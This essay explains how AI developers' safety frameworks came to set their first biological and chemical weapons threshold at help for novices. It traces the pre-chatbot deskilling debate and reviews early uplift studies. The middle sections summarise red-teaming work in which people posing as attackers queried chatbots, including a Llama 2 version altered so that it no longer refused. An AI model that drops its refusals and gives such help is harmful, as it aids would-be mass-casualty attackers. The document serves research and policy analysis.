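# How frontier safety frameworks came to set their lowest weapons tier at novice uplift

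## What is a weapons threshold, and who counts as a novice?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists the abilities that would make its models dangerous and the protections it will put in place once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These documents regularly cover weapons, usually under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), with most of the attention on biological weapons. A weapons threshold is the point at which a model could help an attacker so much that the developer's ordinary protections are no longer enough.

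The best-known frameworks come from three companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework (Beta) on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and their first serious weapons obligations now apply at roughly the same point, when a model gives substantial help to people with little training or, in Google DeepMind's version, few resources. OpenAI calls this "novice uplift", a phrase Fortune (2025) repeated in June 2025 when OpenAI warned that its models would soon be capable of it. The choice of novices needs explaining, because an expert would need less help to make a weapon and a state programme could do far more damage.

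### How a framework works

Developers follow much the same steps. They first describe who might misuse a model, what harm that person could do, and where they would get stuck without help. In its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, out of reach with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through other policies.

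A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that, once reached, requires specified safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers, compares this with other kinds of threshold. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a model can do. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, would measure what people care about, but that probability is very hard to estimate. Most developers have chosen capability thresholds as a compromise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve published policies, a count that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

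The developer then tests its models to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of them, so testers use a version that rarely or never refuses dangerous questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also required testers to assume that outsiders might steal the model or find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past its refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. If the results leave doubt, it can add slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies.

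The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden of proof on the company, which had to show that a model was well below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed and apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its first set of heightened safeguards. These make the model hard for users to misuse and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not by a state that specifically targets the company.

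OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards are in place. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what those safeguards would be.

Developers have more often triggered safeguards because they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold than because they had proof that it had. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower weapons threshold in May 2025 as a provisional precaution. Later that year, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. By August 2026 the precaution was routine at OpenAI, which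 again treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna models as High for biology and chemistry.

So the threshold a company applies in practice can differ from the one it wrote down. A company that demands strong evidence before it rules out a danger will apply safeguards earlier than its wording suggests, and earlier than a company with the same wording that accepts weaker evidence.

The "compulsory" measures are also the companies' own promises. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law, as Anterola and colleagues point out, penalises a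 developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so much still depends on each company's wording.

Companies can also change that wording. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework after one of its models came close to the critical level for cyberattacks.

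### Uplift needs a baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with only the resources they are assumed to have anyway. Those resources are the baseline, and uplift means very little unless the baseline is stated.

How much a chatbot helps depends on who uses it and what they are compared with. Suppose a hundred people who have never built a bicycle wheel try to build one with a chatbot's help, and sixty end up with a wheel that spins without wobbling. If fifty-five out of a similar hundred succeed with online videos, the uplift is five people in a hundred. If the comparison group gets only a box of parts and ten succeed, the uplift is fifty. If the people using the chatbot are bicycle mechanics, the uplift is probably close to zero, because they could already build a wheel without it.

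Uplift will become harder to judge over time. In a few years, the comparison group will have free chatbots, perhaps about as good as the one being tested. A new model would then add almost nothing, however capable it is. A long series of small improvements could greatly increase what beginners can do without any single model showing much uplift.

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this by fixing the baseline at a past date. Anthropic uses online resources as of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Amazon instead compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting, but worries that it could become too rigid as the world changes, and leaves open which baseline is right. Even with a fixed year, someone has to work out what people could have done with the resources available then.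 Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is "hard to make in practice".

Anterola and colleagues put the idea into arithmetic. For each route to harm they take the number of attempts in a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between two products:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

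Uplift to one would-be attacker raises P. If the help also draws in people who would never have tried, N rises too. They could estimate the numbers for cyberattacks, though only roughly and with a lot of guesswork, but found the evidence for biology too thin to support any figure. This probably partly explains why the frameworks rely on adjectives. Developers write that uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that each company has to judge for itself what those words mean.

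### The ladder of actors

A weapons threshold has to specify who is being helped, because uplift depends on who that is. Thresholds usually distinguish three levels of actor. A novice, the lowest level, has at most basic technical training and no specialised weapons-relevant expertise. An expert has specialised training, typically a doctorate in a related field. A state programme, the highest level, has teams of experts and the money and laboratories to keep them working.

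Thresholds also differ in whether they cover known threats, which are weapons of a kind that already exists, or novel threats, which are newly designed weapons. A novel weapon could be worse than anything in the historical record, and existing defences might not work against it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate threshold for each kind, and the one for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

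The two scales tend to go together, with novices paired with known threats and experts with novel ones. This makes sense because a novice who wants a known weapon lacks knowledge that many specialists already have. For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks the scarce resource is world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Its upper threshold covers a model that could substitute for one of them on a well-funded team.

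But the order of the rungs is less simple than it looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has three tiers for CBRN risks:

- Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public information, or that give minor uplift to experts.
- Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
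- Tier 3 covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can do the whole job with no human involved.

Help for experts can rank below or above help for novices, depending on how much help the model gives. Even a fairly weak model can save a specialist some time on work she more or less knows how to do, because she can interpret a vague answer and catch a wrong one. A beginner can do neither, so helping him complete the same work takes a much better model. Helping an expert do something no expert has done before is harder still. Because "help for experts" can describe either a mild danger or an extreme one, readers would learn very little from a threshold that named only the actor.

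Companies also define skill levels differently. Anthropic's lowest level covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft, whose thresholds appear in the Frontier Model Forum's brief, uses a similar education as its example of a *medium*-skilled actor and has a separate category for low-skilled actors.

### Three things "novice" can mean

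The word "novice" is also ambiguous. A person can be a weak attacker because they have little skill, little money or no organisation behind them. These often go together, but they don't have to. An unemployed virologist has plenty of skill but may have little money and no organisation. A wealthy extremist group may have nobody who has ever worked in a laboratory.

Most developers define a novice by lack of skill. Anthropic made this unusually clear in 2025, when it assumed an attacker who starts with no specialised expertise but has funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI also defines its novice by training, as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and leaves money out of the definition. It mentions organisation when it describes the resulting risk, which is terrorism by non-state actors. Google DeepMind defines its attacker by resources instead. Its "low-resourced actor", widened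 to "low to medium resourced" by September 2025, could be an unemployed virologist but might not include a wealthy group.

The difference matters for a model that is useless to beginners but makes the work much cheaper for people who already have training. On a plain reading, such a model should count under Google DeepMind's threshold but not under Anthropic's lower threshold.

It also affects what a test can prove. An experiment in which students follow a model's advice in a fully equipped laboratory measures the skill barrier, but it can't show whether someone acting alone could have obtained the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not overcome that kind of obstacle.

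### The lowest level that binds

The entry trigger is the lowest weapons threshold at which a framework requires special safeguards, which need not be the framework's lowest level. OpenAI's first framework had "low" and "medium" levels beneath High, but the company dropped those terms in April 2025 because the levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. A level beneath the novice one has since returned as Tier 1 of the Frontier Governance Framework, but in the 2025 Preparedness Framework the first level that requires special safeguards is High, which has essentially the same wording as Tier 2. As of May 2025, Microsoft also had a medium level, for models that give an existing expert some assistance with a known threat. Whether that counts as an exception depends on what Microsoft has to do when a model reaches that level.

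Models below the entry trigger also have safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, every model had to meet a lower standard, ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing rules on use, and paying outsiders who found serious jailbreaks. Reaching the entry trigger adds to the developer's obligations.

With that qualification, it is fair to say that the frameworks begin with novices. The claim would be false if it covered every level a company has written down, because OpenAI also describes a model that helps experts a little and has chosen not to require any special safeguard for it.

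## Did biosecurity experts expect amateurs to gain weapons skills before chatbots?

Some biosecurity experts expected amateurs to gain weapons skills, but they mostly forecast this for a decade or two ahead, and the people they feared most were often people with doctorates. For about twenty years before ChatGPT, biologists, security analysts and sociologists argued over deskilling, in which tasks come to need less expert training than they once did. Both sides accepted that this had already happened to some laboratory techniques. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) that undergraduates and even advanced high school students could use a few standard methods of genetic engineering. The two sides disagreed about whether harder work would also come to need less training, and whether that would be enough to give a terrorist a weapon.

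Much of the answer depended on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing that written instructions convey poorly. *What rough beast?* (Mukunda, Oye and Mohr, 2009) gives an example from the First World War. France had lost factories to the German army, so it sent American manufacturers the secret blueprints of its main artillery piece. The American guns weren't good enough until French workmen showed the factories how to make them. The paper adds that a modern automated factory would need only an emailed design file. Machines and files can replace hands-on skill, and the question was how far this would happen in biology.

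### The case that skills would spread

Synthetic biology tries to make living things easier to engineer, partly by building them from standard, interchangeable pieces of DNA. Rob Carlson, one of the field's early figures, published charts in 2003 that showed the cost of making DNA falling and laboratory productivity rising. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), Carlson began his article by announcing that the home molecular laboratory was not far off, and he called the spread of skills inevitable.

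The charts became famous as "Carlson curves", and people read more into them than Carlson had intended. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005), he pointed out that a journalist had coined the name and that the plots were meant to give a sense of rising productivity, not a quantitative prediction. They are also weak evidence about skill, because a falling price means that more people can afford the materials, but they may not know how to use them. Jefferson and colleagues also found that the price had more or less stalled after 2008.

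Mukunda and colleagues studied skill directly, through eight long, anonymous interviews with leading figures in synthetic biology and biosecurity, followed by conversations with more than thirty other people. Every synthetic biologist in the first round named deskilling as one of the field's most important features. One founder said of tacit knowledge, "It's a major goal for me to remove that lore." The researchers concluded that the field had launched "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and therefore on one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

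The interviews are better evidence of what synthetic biologists wanted than of what they had achieved, because the interviewees were describing the promise of their own field. Two of the three interviewers also worked for a synthetic biology research centre at the time. But Mukunda and colleagues wrote that progress in biotechnology had so far largely failed to remove the need for tacit knowledge. They expected synthetic biology to have minimal effects on security in the near term and to give attackers a modest advantage in the medium term. They thought that amateurs who did biology at home had neither the wish nor the ability to cause serious harm, but that this could change within ten years.

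They also thought safeguards would work best against the weakest attackers. Their proposed measures, even combined, probably wouldn't stop a highly skilled or well-funded group, but they could remove the threat from less capable people and delay everyone else.

American officials were often less cautious. In 2008, a commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It said they could get a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, told a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention that "college-level chemistry and biology" and some inexpensive supplies would be enough to make a crude but effective weapon. Anthropic later wrote roughly that level of training into its lower threshold. Clinton acknowledged that other governments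 doubted the danger because no mass attack had happened. The commission's deadline passed without a mass-casualty biological attack by terrorists. This counts against its forecast, although a few years without an attack are weak evidence about a rare event.

By the 2020s the warnings came with numbers. Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US House of Representatives that as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands of people soon might. A year later, Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people could follow the most straightforward published methods for producing a virus. He started with about 2,500 doctorates in virology awarded in the United States over twenty years, added at least three times as many scientists from neighbouring fields, and assumed that the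 United States trains a third of the world's total:

(2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000

All 30,000 have doctorates, so none is a novice in the sense the frameworks use. But Esvelt expected skills to keep spreading, eventually to novices. He wrote that a typical advance from a leading laboratory takes one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and people with moderate skills, and twelve or thirteen to reach high school students. Such figures depend partly on judgement. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2024) traces 22 biotechnologies that began between 1937 and 2012, and dates some of its milestones using its authors' own ratings of the resources each technique required.

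Esvelt thought the 30,000 lacked information more than skill, because nobody had yet publicly identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. He wanted governments to discourage research that might identify one. He also estimated that more than a thousand people would want to cause mass death. Most of them couldn't do original research, but a few might already have the training to follow someone else's instructions, or might get it.

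### The case that skill would stay scarce

The sceptics thought this picture left out most of what happens in a laboratory. Tucker, who set out both positions, divided tacit knowledge into two kinds. An individual learns personal tacit knowledge from a master or through long trial and error, and tends to lose it without practice. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team of specialists with complementary skills, so a terrorist group couldn't acquire it by recruiting just one of them.

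In 2002, virologists in the United States built a virus from its published genetic sequence, using materials that anyone in the field could buy, and many commentators feared that terrorists could now do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how science and technology develop, examined the experiment in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013). She argues that it worked only because the researchers had developed a feel for the work that their paper didn't convey. People without that feel failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written method and free access to the materials, and specialists in the same virus found the skill hard to acquire.

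This casts some doubt on Esvelt's estimate, which assumes that a relevant doctorate is enough. He would answer that by 2022 written methods had become much more detailed so that readers could manage without the tacit knowledge, and that this had broadly worked. Both views could be right about their own period. But the estimate counts people with qualifications, and nobody had tested how many of them could do the work.

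Vogel also contrasted two models of how biotechnology develops. In the "biotech revolution" model, information and tools spread steadily and the threat grows with them. In the "biotech evolution" model, which she favours, progress depends on institutions, money and local know-how, and a new invention typically takes 35 years to become useful. Esvelt's twelve or thirteen years is an estimate of how soon students can repeat a technique, whereas Vogel's figure is for how long an invention takes to become a dependable product, so the two don't conflict. His figure is probably the better guide to single steps, but hers seems closer for a weapon, which requires many steps that all work.

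Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Managers also had to organise the work so that specialists learned from one another. Secrecy made this harder because people hiding their work can't share knowledge freely. Tucker noted that difficult techniques take many attempts, and that a covert group may not have the time or the stable workplace for them.

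Jefferson and colleagues listed deskilling first among five "myths" about synthetic biology. They objected that policymakers kept describing a speculative future as if it had arrived, when professional laboratories were still struggling to make standard biological parts work. By "myth" they didn't mean that deskilling was false or that there was no threat. They also doubted that engineering makes work easy for everybody. Aircraft manufacturers use well-understood parts and systematic methods, but a member of the public still can't build an airliner.

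Both sides cited iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which university teams build biological systems from standard parts. Mukunda and colleagues pointed to its growth from five teams in 2004 to 112 teams and 1,700 participants in 2009. Jefferson and colleagues cited researchers who had followed the teams at work. These researchers found that senior academics gave the students a lot of guidance, that those with biological training tended to do the laboratory work, and that many experiments failed and had to be repeated. One student who had hoped to get laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics and then use them. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how many could work alone.

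Earlier predictions of deskilling had also gone wrong. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry's research on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when promoters promised that amateur gardeners would soon create new varieties with radiation and chemicals. The methods produced new roses and orchids but never became amateur methods. Tucker had warned in 2006 that a "hacker culture" might grow up around synthetic biology. By 2011 he thought deskilling was affecting some techniques much more than others, and he called its future an open question.

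The question was still open three years later. Jefferson and colleagues held a workshop in London for 23 scientists, social scientists, journalists and policy experts. Its report, also titled *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), records that some participants expected the skill barriers to become irrelevant because synthetic biology was an engineering discipline, while others disputed this.

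### Aum Shinrikyo

Experts had very few real attempts to argue about, and Aum Shinrikyo's came up constantly. This Japanese cult came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, apparently harming nobody. But its two nerve gas attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

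The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program drew little attention until Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated it for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of that project, found grounds in it for "both comfort and concern".

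Aum Shinrikyo's failure is reassuring because the cult had advantages that most would-be attackers lack. But its chief biologist had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one he needed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, told an audience in 2011 that biological weapons work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek thinks the cult probably failed at the first stage and would have failed at a later one if it had got further. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already taken the failure as a sign of how much mass-casualty bioterrorism requires.

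Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Aum had the same organisational troubles as larger state programmes. The details GSN reported from Danzig's study fit her argument well. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's leader, and the cult shelved its weapons work several times for fear of the Japanese police, even though the police were remarkably lax.

The concern is that many of Aum's mistakes were avoidable. Bleek attributes the cult's failure about equally to its bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and a later group might make fewer mistakes. The cult also kept trying after each failure. Danzig compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette. Most turn out to be harmless, but "some chambers are loaded", as the think tank that published his study put it when promoting the work (CNAS, 2011). Fox News' *Study* reported his view that synthetic biology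 and smaller chemical equipment had raised the risk from small groups. Esvelt cared less about the failure than about the man in charge of the programme, a trained virologist who wanted to commit mass murder. Esvelt argued that someone with the same education and resources could get much further today.

Aum's members were not novices as the frameworks define the term. The cult was rich and well staffed, and it mainly lacked the right skill. If such a group failed, complete beginners would very likely have failed in the same years. But Aum's trouble came partly from a specialist working outside his field, so the case leaves open what the cult might have done with a patient adviser from the right one. People began to raise a similar worry about chatbots in 2023.

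In the other famous case of the period, anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people. Mukunda and colleagues attribute the letters to an expert, a scientist from a US weapons laboratory.

### How the National Academies weighed skill

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, which ranked possible misuses of the field by how much they should concern the government. Its expert committee judged each misuse on four factors: how usable the technology was; how well the result would work as a weapon; the expertise, resources and size of organisation needed; and how well defenders could prevent or respond to an attack. All else being equal, the committee was less concerned about tasks that fewer people could manage.

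The committee ranked re-creating known viruses among its highest concerns and creating entirely new pathogens much lower, because the knowledge needed to design one barely existed. The frameworks later drew a similar line between known and novel threats, but their novice thresholds include the user's skill level in the definition. The committee treated skill as one factor among several, so a task that demanded real expertise could still rank near the top if the other factors were bad enough.

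### What AI policy inherited

AI developers inherited a way of describing attackers by the obstacles they face, and a disagreement over whether information is the main one. Esvelt thought it nearly was for thousands of trained people, so on his view the main danger is a model that gives an expert a missing fact. Vogel thought analysts had concentrated on written information because it was easy to see, and had neglected the skills needed to use it. On Vogel's view, a model that only repeats published information adds little for anyone, but one that could teach and correct mistakes might matter a great deal, especially to beginners.

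How much a model could teach depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Jefferson and colleagues describe some of it as "weak", meaning that people could write it down but haven't, and a chatbot could plausibly supply a lot of that. They also describe bodily skill, which people get only through practice. Members of an amateur biology group in Manchester found handling a pipette the hardest part of one routine exercise, and the more experienced members said the technique had taken weeks to learn. Advice might shorten those weeks, but nobody in this debate had measured by how much. Tucker had asked for evidence instead of anecdotes, and suggested interviews with scientists, studies of how technologies move between laboratories, and close observation of people at work. He did not suggest measuring uplift directly, which researchers have since done with chatbots in the laboratory.

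## What evidence in 2023 and early 2024 said chatbots would help non-experts?

The belief that chatbots would help non-experts make weapons took hold in 2023, based mostly on expert judgement and a few small exercises. None of the exercises included a comparison group with only internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in September and December 2023, before the final results of the first two controlled tests came out in January 2024. Neither test found a statistically significant effect, and in the one that compared experts with students, the experts gained more.

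### Expert testers and a classroom exercise

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company tested for them. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that specialists tested whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information was "most likely to be useful" to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training.

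But the testers were experts estimating how much the model would help other people. The card's section on weapons doesn't give the number of testers or questions. It reports that many answers were too vague or inaccurate to use, that longer answers contained more mistakes, and that the mistakes often looked persuasive. These problems matter most for beginners because they need the longest explanations.

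Gaulkin (2023) interviewed several people for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, including Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had tested the model for about ten hours. She found its detailed, step-by-step answers "a little bit novel" but wasn't alarmed. Gaulkin also reported that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods, so the hours saved are best read as the testers' impression. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told him that research might not be the biggest obstacle to getting weapons of mass destruction, much as sceptics had argued in the older debate about deskilling.

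*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise in which non-scientists used chatbots during a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of AI system behind a chatbot.) Students and instructors without graduate training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, and members could also search the web on their own devices. They asked the chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic, then told the class what they had learned.

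The paper concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic-class viruses, chatbots would make them widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, had estimated in 2022 that 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the published methods. He and his colleagues now argued that a chatbot could replace much of that training.

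Soice and colleagues had about ten people use chatbots for an hour, which is too little to show that chatbots would help non-experts. They called it a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. It involved no laboratory work and had no comparison group using only search engines. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, though they attributed this more to the lack of a publicly known virus likely to cause one than to the chatbots.

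### Language models and design tools

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023), a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, offered a theoretical basis for the concern about non-experts. He distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and, perhaps eventually, whole organisms. He expected language models mainly to give more people access to what specialists could already do, and design tools mainly to help sophisticated groups cause worse harm than anyone could before. If both kinds of tool advanced, more people would be able to cause that worse harm. Frameworks that pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones divide the risks in much the same way.

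He also explained that a chatbot might help a beginner more than a search engine does because it can draw on many sources at once, explain them at the user's level and raise problems the user didn't know to ask about. He thought chatbots might supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as unwritten tips and some of a team's collective knowledge, but little physical skill. He added that if laboratory work seemed easier, more people might attempt it, and one of them might succeed.

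Sandbrink had no experiment to support this argument, and he called the risks "still largely speculative". His historical examples were also poor evidence about novices. He suggested that a chatbot might have helped the chief scientists of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, but both were trained biologists working outside their specialities.

### Anthropic's warning to the Senate

Anthropic spent six months of 2023 testing its own model with biosecurity experts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) reports that some steps in causing biological harm depended on knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. The company found that AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested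 a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

The forecast rested on how fast AI was improving. Amodei told the senators that they could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the training methods. He put the yearly growth in the number of chips at two to five times. Chip speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, his figures give:

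- slowest case: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 6 times a year
- fastest case: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

The calculations are strong evidence that models would soon be much better, but they can't show when a model would become capable of a particular step in making a weapon, or who could then use it.

On the second point, Amodei's wording was less specific than the press coverage. He wrote that AI could widen "the range of actors" able to carry out a large attack, and Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying "many more actors". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that AI could help "otherwise unskilled" people, but the word "unskilled" isn't in his written testimony. A model that fills in a few expert steps is most useful to someone who can already do the rest, and who probably has some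 training.

The next day, the company published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes more than 150 hours of red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The experts used the model through a special interface without the monitoring that applied to the public version. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas, and that larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could help attackers work faster than they could with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

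This was the most intensive testing that any developer had described in public, but outsiders could not check it because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, although it briefed officials and offered to brief senators privately. Anthropic had also not yet measured what mattered most for uplift, which was how much faster a person works with a model than with a search engine. It listed that as a future experiment. Amodei's two-to-three-year window began in July 2025, two months after Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4.

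### A model that anyone can alter

By October 2023, researchers had extended the argument to models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants had to seek a dangerous virus while stating openly that they meant to use it as a weapon. They questioned Meta's original Llama 2 model and a version that other people had altered so that it would stop refusing.

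Meta's version stood in for a future model with excellent safeguards and almost always refused to help. The altered version showed what might happen to such a model after its developer released the weights, and it almost always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed in one to three hours, though one came very close.

The researchers could get all the information from the altered model in under an hour, but only by recognising and ignoring its wrong answers. Participants wasted a lot of time on invented facts and citations. This suggests that the models of 2023 were more useful to people who already knew the subject. Gopal and colleagues didn't report results separately for beginners and trained biologists, so their study can't confirm this.

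### The missing control group

Participants in both the MIT exercise and the Llama 2 study could search the web as well as use a chatbot. Neither study had a control group with only the internet, so neither could measure uplift. Sandbrink made this objection to the MIT exercise in a December 2023 revision of his paper.

The blogger 1a3orn (2023) made the fullest version of the criticism that autumn in *Propaganda or Science*, which checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper about open-source models and found that none gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were Anthropic's statements, which were based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest relied on one "extremely questionable" experiment without a control group. On 2 November, freedomandutility (2023) shared the post on another forum in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism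 risk* and called for better experiments, perhaps by the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, to which several of the researchers belonged, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. One of Gopal's co-authors accepted that a group using only Google would have made their study more rigorous. The SecureBio employee added that researchers in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. The blogger answered that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in everything they do show.

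Most defenders of the research replied that their concern was future models. Models were improving fast, so a poor result in 2023 was weak evidence of how they would perform in 2025. One commenter compared the task to building a web application, which a person can learn to do from the internet over many hours or ask a chatbot to do. Gopal and colleagues had similarly argued in their paper that a chatbot made it quicker to understand the information and judge whether a plan was feasible, and that people are more likely to try what looks easy. They did not claim that the information was unobtainable elsewhere.

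The reply about progress was reasonable, and it justified watching for a danger before anyone had measured one. But a claim about speed is a comparison, so testing it still required an experiment with a control group. Progress in general also left open whether better models would most help novices or people with half the necessary training, and in 2023 nobody had data that could settle this.

### RAND's test of attack planning

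The first controlled study came from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which presented it on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people play attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

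Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussing their disagreements before giving final scores. RAND multiplied each plan's biology and operations scores and took the square root, which gives an uneven plan a lower score than a simple average would. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of almost 2.9.

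Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to use. Several teams complained that the chatbot refused their questions or that checking its answers took too long.

The study compared four teams with eight, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The teams also weren't made up of novices, since RAND aimed for each to include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

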